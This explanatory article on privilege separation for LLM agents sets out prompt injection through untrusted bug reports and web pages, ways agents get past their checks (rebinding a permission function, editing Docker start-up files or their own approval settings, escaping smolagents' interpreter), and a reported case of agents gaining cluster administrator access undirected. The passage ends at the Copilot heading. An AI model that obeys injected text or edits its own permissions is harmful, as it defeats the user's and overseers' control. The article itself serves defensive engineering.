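# Privilege separation between a language model and its host system

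## What the model can reach and what must be kept from it

Privilege separation means building a computer system so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few rights, while the part with many rights is small and shielded. Operating systems have relied on it for decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence because of agents. In an agent, a program runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model specifies, such as editing files or running code. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, who can put instructions in it. The damage those instructions can do depends on which parts of the host (the computer and programs around the model) the agent can change.

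A coding assistant might work for the maintainer of a small software project where anyone can file a bug report. When the maintainer asks for a fix to the newest bug, the assistant reads the report, finds the faulty code and edits it. The assistant is both useful and dangerous because it reads what a stranger wrote and can change files on the maintainer's disk.

### The agent loop

The model does less in this arrangement than it appears to. It takes in text and returns text, usually on a server far away. A program on the maintainer's computer, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. With the bug report as the task, the steps run like this:

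1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see. In Codex this includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the user's standing instructions, the current folder and, at the end, the maintainer's request.
2. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns text. That text is either a final answer or a tool call, a request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. Here the model asks for the newest bug report.
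3. The harness finds the tool call in the reply, runs the function and appends the result to the context. The stranger's report now stands in the same text as the maintainer's request.
4. The harness sends the longer context back. The model asks to see a source file, then to save a corrected version, then to run the project's tests, and the harness handles each request in the same way.
5. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, for instance a short account of the repair.

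As Bolin notes, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so one line from the maintainer may set off many actions that the maintainer never looks at.

The model never writes to the disk itself. The harness, or a program the harness started, makes any change to a file. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about an assistant that sorts a user's files: the model alone has no access to files or to the operating system, so a developer has to supply tools. The model can therefore do to the host only what the harness and its tools allow. If the bug-fixing assistant had only two tools, one for reading reports and one for posting replies, then no report, however cleverly written, could cause a change to a source file unless the harness or the tools had a flaw.

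Coding agents usually have a much broader tool, one that runs any command the model writes. Unless a sandbox restricts them, these commands can do anything the user's own account can do. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what a program can read, write and contact, but it may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool. Users can also connect tools from outside servers, typically through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Codex does not sandbox those. Bolin says those tools must provide their own safeguards. Finding out what an agent can reach therefore requires checking each of its tools.

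### Prompt injection

Suppose the stranger who wrote the bug report describes a crash, then adds a paragraph asking any AI assistant that reads it to alter an unrelated file. If the model complies and returns the tool call, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text a model reads so that the model acts for the text's author instead of its user.

A human programmer would notice that the paragraph came from the reporter and carries no authority. A model cannot reliably do this. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why on the centre's behalf in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent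 it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

A language model has no second channel of this kind. It takes one sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to follow. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Harnesses do attach labels. Codex, for example, gives each item in the context a role and ranks system and developer messages above the user's. But the labels reach the model as part of the same sequence. Training can teach a model to give them weight, but nothing outside the model enforces the ranking.

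David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. But the lack of a built-in boundary does not prove that a well-trained model will fail often. Training models to favour the real instructions, marking outside text as data and scanning for attacks all make attacks harder. However, an attacker can keep rephrasing and can usually try again easily, so a defence that holds nearly every time still isn't a boundary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to image recognition, where deliberately misleading inputs remain an open problem after more than a decade of research. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current class of models can offer reliable guarantees. They also put little faith in asking the user to approve each sensitive action, because tired users approve unsafe ones.

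David C advises designers to plan for a successful injection. They should imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then limit the damage with safeguards that contain no language model. For the bug-fixing assistant, this means imagining the stranger using the assistant's tools from the maintainer's computer.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The oldest answer to this problem is least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the rights its task requires. The assistant needs to read reports, edit source files and run tests, but it doesn't need to edit the maintainer's login scripts.

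David C passes on a stricter version from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model's rights should shrink to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The rule suits an assistant that reads email from strangers, who should not be able to use privileged tools. It works badly for the bug report, because the stranger who wrote it has no right to edit the project. An assistant that had read the report could not edit the project either, and the maintainer would have to fix the bug by hand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept a similar limitation. They hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Agents built to their designs, including one that divides the work between two models, therefore cannot do arbitrary tasks. A coding agent that repairs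 bugs on request has to keep some right to write, but its designers can still choose which files that right covers.

Choosing a program's rights well is hard because the program can hold a right for a good reason and then use it for the wrong person. The classic account, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write to files in its home directory so that it could record statistics there, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer found out the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to make it, and the compiler overwrote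 the billing records.

Every check had worked as its designers intended. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence for the home directory, and its programmers could not specify which one a particular write should use. A program is a confused deputy when it uses its own rights to act for someone who lacks them.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes first. The compiler could refuse certain file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and customers sometimes had good reason to send output to another directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen logical operators to write them down. Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write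 to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

The bug-fixing assistant is in the compiler's position. Its rights come from the maintainer, the choice of file can come from the stranger, and to the operating system it is only a program running under the maintainer's account. The one difference, which David C stresses, is that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The Tymshare compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. If a model has to declare on whose behalf it is requesting a change, it derives that declaration from the same mixed text, including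 the stranger's paragraph, so some other program has to separate the maintainer's requests from the stranger's.

### Where trusted state lives

The program that decides what the model may do needs information such as a list of permitted commands or a record of which folders the model may write to. The host's trusted components are the code, settings and stored text that it acts on without checking them again. In an agent, these components are in four places, and a model might be able to alter each by a different route.

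While the harness runs, its program memory holds the functions that execute when a tool call arrives, along with the permissions currently in force. Operating systems keep the memory of separate processes apart, so a model normally cannot reach this memory. It can if the harness runs code the model wrote inside the harness's own process.

Files on disk are much easier to reach, because editing files is a coding agent's job. Bolin explains that a settings file in the user's home directory can specify where Codex finds the model's base instructions, supply further instructions, list outside tool servers and set the address to which the harness sends its requests. Anyone who can write to such a file can control how the agent behaves when the harness next loads it. Files that belong to other programs, such as build scripts and editor settings, are also a risk, because the host will act on them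 later, often with more rights than the agent had.

The tool descriptions in the context are a third place. "Function definition" can mean either the host code that runs when a tool is called or the description of the tool that the model sees, and the description may not match the code. In Codex, the description consists of a name, a sentence or so on the tool's purpose, and a list of arguments. Whoever runs an outside server writes the descriptions of its tools, and the server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. The model cannot edit a description, because the harness ordinarily only appends to the context. But another party can, and the model will read the edited description as part of its instructions.

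The last item is stored memory, the notes and standing instructions that a harness saves and puts into later contexts. The model often writes these itself. Similarly, when the context grows too long within a single conversation, Codex's harness replaces the history with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary and the harness used it as the new starting point. When a sentence from a bug report is carried into a summary or a saved note, it can end up with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

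A change to the harness's memory or settings file can alter what the host permits, regardless of what the model later returns. Changing a tool description or a saved note affects which requests the model is likely to output, but the harness can still refuse them. This less direct change may be harder to spot, because the altered text looks like any other text.

### Integrity, secrecy and the rule for both halves of the system

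Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means nobody makes an unauthorized change, from secrecy or confidentiality, which means nobody reads what they shouldn't. The Tymshare incident was a failure of integrity alone, because the company lost its billing records but the customer learned nothing from them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and worked out how it relates to information-flow integrity.

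An agent can fail to protect either secrecy or integrity. If the bug-fixing assistant copies a password into a public reply, it breaks secrecy without changing any file on the maintainer's disk, so protecting a settings file against changes would not prevent this. Write protection is a rule, enforced outside the restricted program, that lets the program read something but not change it. This is usually enough for a list of permissions, because a model that can read its limits is still bound by them unless it can also rewrite them. Integrity also takes some priority over secrecy here, because a program that can edit its own permissions can often grant itself the right to read more files or contact more servers.

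The model must not be able to change whatever decides its rights, either directly or through another program. If the assistant may edit anything in the project folder and its list of permitted commands is a file in that folder, it can add commands to the list. Moving the list elsewhere does not help if the assistant can change a script that another program will run with permission to edit the list. An instruction in the context to leave the settings alone does not protect them either. Codex describes its sandbox to the model in a message, but it enforces the limits outside the model.

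The danger exists even without an attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that took "dangerous actions that no human directed" during internal evaluations in July 2026 and gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines.

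## How operating systems protect trusted memory

Operating systems faced a version of this problem long before language model agents existed. Even if a program contains errors or an attacker has taken control of it, the system must prevent it from changing the data that determines its rights, and this protection starts in the processor.

### Page permissions and kernel mode

MIT's *Virtual Memory/Page tables* (2025), a set of operating systems lecture notes, begins with the example of a shell with a bug that sometimes makes it write to a random memory address. If all programs shared one memory with the kernel, the core of the operating system, that write could corrupt the kernel or any of the programs. Kernels therefore give each process (a running program) its own address space. The processor translates the virtual addresses a program uses into physical locations using a page table, which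 the kernel fills in separately for each process. A process cannot refer to a physical location that is missing from its table.

The table also holds permissions, stored as one-bit flags in the entry for each page of memory, which is typically 4,096 bytes. The xv6 guide's *Paging hardware*, which describes a small teaching system, lists separate flags that control whether a page can be read, written to, or executed, and whether programs in user mode can use it at all. According to the University of San Francisco's *sv39 paging*, the hardware checks these flags on every access, so a program cannot skip the check.

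A program that could edit its own page table could grant itself any permission. Processors prevent this with two modes. Only code in kernel mode can change page tables, and nearly all applications run in user mode. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains the principle with simpler hardware. One register held the limits of the memory a program could use, and the processor would not load new limits unless a "privileged state bit" was on. A user program could turn the bit on only through an instruction that also transferred control to the supervisor, the equivalent of today's kernel, at a planned entry point. The program could therefore request a service without running its own code with the supervisor's rights. Saltzer and Schroeder note that protection mechanisms may "also protect their own implementation", and here the supervisor kept its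 table of limits in its own memory, where those same limits kept user programs out.

Kernels use the same flags to separate code from data. In the San Francisco course's system, a program can read and execute its code pages but not write to them. It can read and write its stack, which holds working data, but not execute it. Because no page is both writable and executable, an attacker who gets bytes into a program's data can neither run them as instructions nor overwrite the existing code. *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, applies this rule to the kernel's own memory. It allows exceptions for features such as debugging breakpoints, for which the kernel briefly makes a page writable, updates it and restores the old permissions.

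### Read-only function tables

A kernel must protect its code and also the data that determines which code runs next. This data includes many function pointers, which are the addresses of functions the kernel will call later. For example, a table might hold the addresses of the functions that open, read and write a certain type of file. If an attacker overwrites an entry, the kernel will call a different function with its full rights, even though no instruction has changed. Protecting these pointers is the closest precedent for protecting function definitions in an agent's harness, which also has to look up the host code for each tool the model names.

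Linux developers plan for a worst case in which the attacker can already read and write anywhere in the kernel's memory, so they leave as few function pointers writable as possible. If programmers know a table's contents in advance, they can declare it constant, and the kernel keeps it in read-only memory. Many other values change only during start-up, but programmers cannot declare them constant because the start-up code writes to them. The *arch* commit to the Linux kernel's source code added a memory region for these values, which the kernel makes read-only once start-up has finished. For tables that still need occasional updates, the Linux kernel documentation proposes allowing writes only during the update and only by the processor thread performing it.

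A harness whose tools stay the same throughout a session could freeze its table in a similar way. But read-only pages stop only misdirected writes, because code already running in kernel mode can change the page table itself. On Linux, the superuser, the account with unlimited rights, can add such code by loading a kernel module. The documentation suggests that systems that need protection even from the superuser should accept only signed modules or disable module loading.

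### A login through OpenSSH

Process boundaries can also separate parts of a single application. OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs superuser rights throughout a connection for tasks such as signing messages with the computer's private key and creating terminals. It also has to interpret complicated messages from people who have not yet logged in. When one process did both jobs, an exploitable error in reading those messages could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

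Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server in two. A privileged process, the monitor, never handles the network traffic. An unprivileged child process handles all of it and sends the monitor a request whenever an operation needs special rights. A login with a password runs like this:

1. When a client connects, the monitor starts the child. The child switches to an otherwise unused user account and confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files.
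2. The child and the client begin to agree on encryption keys. The child needs certain numbers from a file it cannot open, so it sends a request, and the monitor returns suitable values.
3. The server has to prove its identity. The child sends the monitor a hash, a short digest of the values exchanged so far, and the monitor signs it. The child receives the signature but never the private key.
4. The client sends a user name. The monitor looks it up, remembers it and reports whether that user may log in.
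5. The client sends a password. The child passes it on, and the monitor checks it and answers yes or no.
6. If the answer is yes, the child hands over the state of the session, including its encryption keys, and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which takes on the user's identity and continues the session with that user's rights and no others.

The new process still depends on the monitor for a few operations. When the process needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes back a file descriptor, which is the kind of capability Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler.

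The monitor keeps a table of permitted requests, which changes as the login proceeds. At the start, the child may send only the requests in steps 2 and 3, once each. After the key exchange, it may only submit a user name, after which it may try to authenticate. If it sends anything else, the monitor shuts down and the connection ends. The monitor itself also determines whether the login succeeded. An attacker who has taken over the child can send any message, but cannot make the monitor record that a correct password was supplied when none was.

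In the divided OpenSSH server, Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code that ran without privilege, or 67.7%, and 8,391 that still needed it. These counts include outside libraries; for OpenSSH's own code, the unprivileged share was 75%. The monitor was 900 lines long. Dividing the server meant changing about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds after the change, compared with 0.775 before.

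They inferred that about two-thirds of future errors would no longer give an attacker extra rights. They called this a "back of the envelope" estimate, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. The record of earlier flaws is better evidence. An integer overflow in a function that processed network packets, a fault in the zlib compression library and a bug in challenge-response authentication could each have given superuser rights to someone who had not logged in. In the divided server, that person would have gained control only of the confined child process. Two other flaws, one in the code for OpenSSH's channels and one in its handling of Kerberos login tickets, let a logged-in user become superuser. After the split, such a user would have kept only their own rights. The design contained even the zlib fault, which no audit of OpenSSH's source could have found because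 it was in someone else's code.

The split does not protect against errors in the privileged third of the code. The monitor's handling of requests is an obvious target for an attacker who controls the child, so the monitor checks every request strictly and accepts few. The attacker can also open network connections from inside the machine or use up its resources. Provos and colleagues assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaw.

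OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory, and its developers have kept dividing the server. In *release 10.0*, from April 2025, they moved the authentication code into a separate program, so the code most exposed to strangers shares no address space with the code for the rest of the connection. heise's *OpenSSH 10 relies on standards for quantum-safe key exchange* links that change to attacks on the login process such as regreSSHion, a flaw disclosed in 2024. In *release 10.5*, from August 2026, the server checks whether it accepts a key's type before parsing the key, so strangers can reach less of the parsing code.

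### Biba's rule

The formal rule behind these designs comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Military computer security had focused on who could read secrets, but Biba asked who could corrupt information. His example was a database of transport routes that anyone might read but that logistics programs would depend on in an emergency.

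Biba's model has subjects, which are active programs, and objects, which hold information. A function *il* gives each subject *s* and object *o* an integrity level. The best-known version, the strict integrity policy, limits both writing and reading:

- *s* may modify *o* only if *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)*. A less trusted subject may not write to a more trusted object, a rule now known as "no write up".
- *s* may observe *o* only if *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)*. A more trusted subject may not read a less trusted object, or "no read down".

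The write rule prevents direct sabotage, and the read rule prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program takes in bad data and then does the damage itself. Together, the rules let each program read only from its own level or above and write only to its own level or below, so information never moves from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs pass it along.

As a result, trusted programs cannot read much of what they might need. Biba described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted object it has read. Biba thought this worked badly in practice, since a program could lose the right to modify files it needed and could recover only by restarting. The ring policy keeps the write rule but drops the read rule, so each trusted program is responsible for validating what it reads.

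OpenSSH is closest to the ring policy. Its monitor has to read messages from a less trusted child, which strict integrity would forbid, and it validates each request, as the ring policy requires. The child also calls on the more trusted monitor with every request, which Biba's mandatory policies forbid. Multics, the operating system Biba was writing for, allowed such calls through controlled entry points called gates, and the monitor's short list of requests serves the same purpose.

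### Integrity levels in Windows

Windows Vista brought a version of Biba's rule to personal computers. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* describes four levels: low, medium, high and system. A standard user's programs normally run at medium, and an administrator's elevated programs at high. Windows compares levels before it checks a file's access list, so a program at low cannot write to a file at medium even if the list permits it. A file with no label counts as medium.

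Internet Explorer's protected mode was the showcase for integrity levels. Microsoft's *Mandatory integrity control in Windows Vista* explains that the browser ran at the low level and could write only to a few places, such as its temporary files and the user's favourites. A malicious web page that took over the browser could not install a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at start-up. It could still read the user's documents, because by default the levels restrict only writing to files.

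Windows does not adopt the "no read down" rule. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that the rule would prevent a user at medium integrity from ever opening anything the browser had saved. It says the system instead assumes that programs handling untrusted data run at a lower level or verify the data before using it, but Windows does not enforce either condition.

Windows also limits how programs can change the labels. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, a program with the right to relabel a file can set the file's level no higher than the program's own. A special privilege removes that limit, but Windows gives it to nobody by default. The same document warns that there is no security boundary between threads at different levels in the same process, and that most applications would do better to start a separate process for less trusted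 work.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Saltzer and Schroeder had already explained why labels and access lists need this care. They wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the file's access rules, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An agent that can edit its own permission settings fails the second check.

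Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial lists eight design principles, offered as warnings instead of absolute rules. One is least privilege, and several others describe what makes the OpenSSH monitor work. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping a protection mechanism small enough to inspect line by line, since ordinary use won't reveal its mistakes. *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions may let an attacker in unnoticed. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since.

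Another of the eight principles, *separation of privilege*, sounds like privilege separation but means that one action requires two keys held by different parties. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that separation of privilege and least privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

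### Where the analogy breaks

A language model causes the most trouble for complete mediation. A harness can check every tool call and identify the model as its source, but the call doesn't show whether a maintainer's request or a stranger's bug report led to it. Page permissions don't help, because they apply to locations in memory, and no hardware marks which words in a model's context are trusted.

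The OpenSSH monitor's decision is also easier. It compares a password with a stored record, and the result does not depend on anything the child process reports. A harness has no stored record of which edits the maintainer would want. The monitor also answers only a handful of fixed requests, while a coding agent's command tool accepts almost any command.

The other difference is that a coding agent often has all its user's rights, whereas Provos and colleagues gave their child process an unused account and an empty directory. On Windows, an agent started by a standard user would normally run at medium integrity. Most of the user's files are also medium, including any settings file the harness keeps among them, so the "no write up" rule lets the agent change them. Running the agent at low integrity would protect the settings, but it would also stop the agent from editing the source code.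 The low-water mark policy would have the same effect as soon as the agent read the bug report. To protect the settings and still let the agent work, a designer has to separate files within one user's account that the operating system treats alike.

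## Model-written code inside the host program: Auto-GPT and smolagents

Separating files within one user's account takes work, but the kernel already keeps each process out of the others' memory. Many developers of agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, gave up this protection by running the model's code inside the harness's process. This was the easy choice because most of these frameworks use Python, which has built-in functions that run text as code. If a user asks for the average of a spreadsheet column, the model writes a few lines of Python, the harness passes them to one of those functions, and the answer comes back at once.

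### Replacing a check in memory

In Python, a function's name is an entry in a table that Python keeps while the program runs. Suppose a harness has a function named *may_write*, which takes a file's location and returns true if the file is in the maintainer's project folder. The harness's file-editing tool calls *may_write* before every change, and each time Python looks up the name in the table and runs whichever function it finds there. Any other code in the process, including the code the check is meant to restrain, can rebind the name, meaning assign a different function to it. If the new function always returns true, the editing tool will still call *may_write* but will change any file the model names.

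This changes nothing on disk, so someone reading the harness's source would still find the correct function, and a log might record that the check ran and passed. Page permissions don't help, because the table is ordinary data that Python must be able to write to. A programmer could wrap the table in an object that rejects new entries, but the wrapper would be in the same memory as the code it was guarding against.

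The model's code cannot alter a check that runs in another process. It can only send that process a request containing the file's location, and the process looks up *may_write* in its own table. This protects the file only if the other process also makes the change and the kernel stops the model's code from making it directly. Otherwise the code can skip the check. The OpenSSH monitor met both conditions.

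### How common the flaw was

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large count of remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities in these frameworks, made in their early years. Such a vulnerability lets an outsider run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. Its tool, LLMSmith, started from the Python functions that run text as code and traced their callers back through a framework's source until it reached a function that application developers would use. The researchers then checked by hand whether a user's prompt could travel the whole route.

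LLMSmith found 51 such routes in 11 frameworks, and 44 of them allowed arbitrary code to run. The final version of the study, published in 2024, lists 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17 of them. The usual cause was that the framework ran whatever the model returned. Some developers had added restrictions inside the process. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data, limited the keywords and functions that generated code could use, but the researchers bypassed these limits with ordinary Python features. They also list function tampering among the known techniques for escaping such restrictions.

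They then tried 51 public web applications that used the vulnerable frameworks or looked as if they might. Attacks succeeded on 17, and on 14 of those an attacker could take lasting control of the server. The 34 failures are weak evidence of good security, because 13 of the applications malfunctioned and 10 could not run code at all. Only two had protected their code execution, by running the code in the visitor's browser instead of on the server. Since the researchers picked applications likely to be vulnerable, the one-third success rate does not apply to all applications of the time.

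The problem outlasted the first wave of frameworks. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, which also traces routes to dangerous functions but then tests them on a running agent. It uses a language model to write plausible requests, measures how close each one comes to the dangerous function, and revises the promising ones. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 widely used open-source agents it tested, and the researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. Some involved database commands rather than Python code, so the figure covers more than shared-process execution.

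### Auto-GPT's start-up files

Auto-GPT was an open-source experiment that became popular in 2023. Given a broad goal, it used a model, usually GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, to break the goal into steps and carry them out by browsing the web, writing files and running Python. LLMSmith found no exploitable route in version 0.4.7, because Auto-GPT ran generated code in Docker containers, which give a program its own view of the file system and hide most of the host from it. A few releases before that version, the containers had failed in two ways.

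Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) reported both flaws. The firm's researchers put instructions on a web page and asked Auto-GPT to summarise it, and the model then ran the researchers' code. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could approve many in advance or turn approval off. Auto-GPT's ordinary file-writing tools could write only to a dedicated workspace folder, so they could not alter the program itself, but code that Auto-GPT ran in its own container was not restricted to that folder.

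Docker launches a container using a start-up file that sets, among other things, which host folders the container can access and with what rights. NVD's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that the copy of this file in Auto-GPT's source repository mounted itself inside the container without write protection. Code run by the agent could therefore change the container's access to the host. The change had no effect on the running session, but when the user next started Auto-GPT, Docker applied the altered file, and the attacker could gain control of the host.

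The flaw affected only people who ran a version before 0.4.3 and started Auto-GPT from the repository's own file instead of the one in the official instructions. Positive Security thought some users probably did this, especially developers. The project merged a fix on June 26, 2023 and released it in version 0.4.3 two days later.

The code shared a folder with Auto-GPT, and a program outside the container trusted a file in that folder, so the code did not need to also share a process with Auto-GPT. Mounting the file read-only would have closed this route, and the agent did not need to change the file to do its work for users.

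CVE-2023-37274 affected people who ran Auto-GPT directly on their own computer. There, the generated code ran in a fresh container that could access only the workspace and did not hold the user's OpenAI key. Positive Security found it ironic that this was tighter than running all of Auto-GPT in Docker. But Auto-GPT first had to save the code to a file, which it did on the host with its own permissions. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274*, from a database of flaws in open-source software, says that a command introduced in version 0.4.1 let the model choose the file's name and did not check it. A name that pointed outside the workspace could make Auto-GPT overwrite any Python file at that location, including its own main program, which would then run without a container the next time Auto-GPT started.

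As with Hardy's compiler, one party supplied the file name and another supplied the right to write to the file. The sandbox worked as designed, but the harness made the harmful change before the sandbox was involved. Auto-GPT had released versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 on June 19, 2023. Positive Security reported the flaw on June 20, and the developers merged a fix on June 21 and included it in version 0.4.3.

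Human approval would not have been a dependable safeguard. Auto-GPT printed the model's text in the same terminal window as its own messages, which it coloured by type. Positive Security found that the model could be led to output colour codes too, so an attacker might have imitated a system message asking for approval. But the firm managed only to turn a line green, and version 0.4.3 also fixed this.

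### The restricted interpreter in smolagents

Smolagents is an agent library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and maintains open-source software for them. The library's main type of agent writes all its actions, including tool calls, as Python code. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* argues that code is better for expressing actions than the usual structured requests, because a model can nest one action in another, repeat actions in a loop and store a result such as an image for later use. Because the actions are code, the harness has to run model-written code at nearly every step.

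By default, smolagents runs that code on the user's machine, in the harness's process, through a restricted interpreter rather than directly in Python. The interpreter parses the code into a syntax tree, a data structure with a branch for each operation, and executes the operations one at a time. It stops with an error if it reaches an operation it has not been programmed to handle. It also blocks imports of packages that are not on an approved list and limits the number of operations to stop endless loops. Hugging Face announced that a later version also checks the value each step returns and blocks dangerous functions and modules.

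This prevents the simple form of rebinding. When the model's code assigns something to a name, the interpreter records the assignment in a separate table and leaves the harness's own names unchanged. The objects are still a weakness, because the numbers, packages and functions that the model's code handles are real Python objects in the harness's memory, with references to many other objects. For example, a harmless package may have imported a harmful one. The interpreter therefore has to block every path from a permitted object to a forbidden one, and its developers have to know all those paths.

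NVD's *CVE-2025-5120* describes an escape from the interpreter in smolagents 1.14.0. An attacker could use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host, despite checks before and during execution. The attacker did not have to alter a file or a setting. Code that escaped the interpreter had the same rights as the harness. GitLab's advisory database lists version 1.17.0 as the fix.

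Less than two months after that advisory appeared, JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reported another escape, CVE-2025-9959, in versions before 1.21.0. The escape used special attributes that Python attaches to objects for internal use, which the interpreter had not fully checked. An attacker needed a prompt injection to get the model to write the code. A third entry, *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, followed in March 2026. It attributes a new code injection flaw, found in a development version of 1.25.0, to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-9959.

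Users can also weaken the interpreter by adding to the list of approved packages, which NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* warns against. The security firm advises limiting generated code to logic, arithmetic, text handling and tool calls, and writing a narrow tool for anything that accesses a database or the internet.

Hugging Face has weakened its security claims about the interpreter over time. An early version of the documentation called it "designed for security", though "not watertight", and suggested remote execution for extra caution. A later version stated that no local Python sandbox can be watertight and that only isolation makes generated code safe to run. The current reference, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, describes the local interpreter as "not a security sandbox". For untrusted code, it directs users to a Docker container or a sandbox hosted by E2B, Modal or Blaxel.

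### Interpreter or separate process

The restricted interpreter has practical advantages. It needs no extra software or account, starts immediately, and keeps values in memory from one step to the next. It also reduces accidental harm. Hugging Face lists model error among the risks of generated code, and an interpreter that blocks unknown packages and endless loops will catch many such errors, even if a determined attacker could get around it. The company says it used the interpreter for many tasks without seeing any damage, which is some evidence that it limits accidents but very little evidence that it would stop an attack.

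The interpreter is hard to secure against an attacker because its developers must anticipate every feature of a large language and every object in the approved packages, and a single mistake gives up the harness's full rights. Patching has not fully solved the problem in other frameworks either. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) retested flaws in a small, hand-picked set of agent frameworks. One of them, PraisonAI, could load tool code from the working folder into its own process. Its developers put that behind an opt-in setting but overlooked another route to the same result, which stayed open until version 4.6.32. Garware called the loading functions directly, so the test confirms the gap in the check but does not demonstrate a complete attack.

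Isolating code makes it slower and less convenient to run. Liu, Deng and colleagues noted that using a separate container for each piece of code slowed Auto-GPT considerably, and that Python in the browser loads slowly and supports few outside packages. The delay may matter less now. According to Hugging Face's reference, Blaxel's virtual machines wake from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model usually takes to write the code.

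Isolation also depends on what passes between the sandbox and the host. When smolagents uses a remote sandbox, the harness stays on the user's machine and calls the model from there. It sends the generated code to the sandbox and gets back only the output, so the user's credentials never leave the machine. Python programs can exchange objects in a format called pickle, but loading a pickled object can run code, so an attack in the sandbox could spread to the harness. smolagents therefore accepts only plain data by default.

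This arrangement fails when the generated code has to call other agents, because those agents need credentials to reach a model. The documented solution is to move the whole system into the sandbox, including the credentials. This still protects the host, but the generated code can again reach the harness that runs it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker confined to any container can still steal the model key stored there or delete users' data from a connected database. A permission check that has to withstand hostile code should be outside the sandbox, along with any credential the code does not need.

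CaMeL, a later design with two models, also relies on a restricted interpreter, but the model that writes its code has not read the untrusted text. Most agents are not built this way, and many run without any isolation. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined eleven open-source agents and found that none turned on a sandbox by default. Only DB-GPT, a data agent, isolated the code it ran. It used WebAssembly, a format that confines a program to its own block of memory.

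## GitHub Copilot in 2025, an agent that could change its own permissions

An attacker who changed Auto-GPT's start-up file had to wait for the user to restart the program. In 2025, researchers found a similar weakness in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), but there the change took effect immediately. In agent mode, Copilot could write to files in the project folder without asking the user, and one of those files held the setting that determined whether it had to ask before taking other actions.

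### From editing files to running commands

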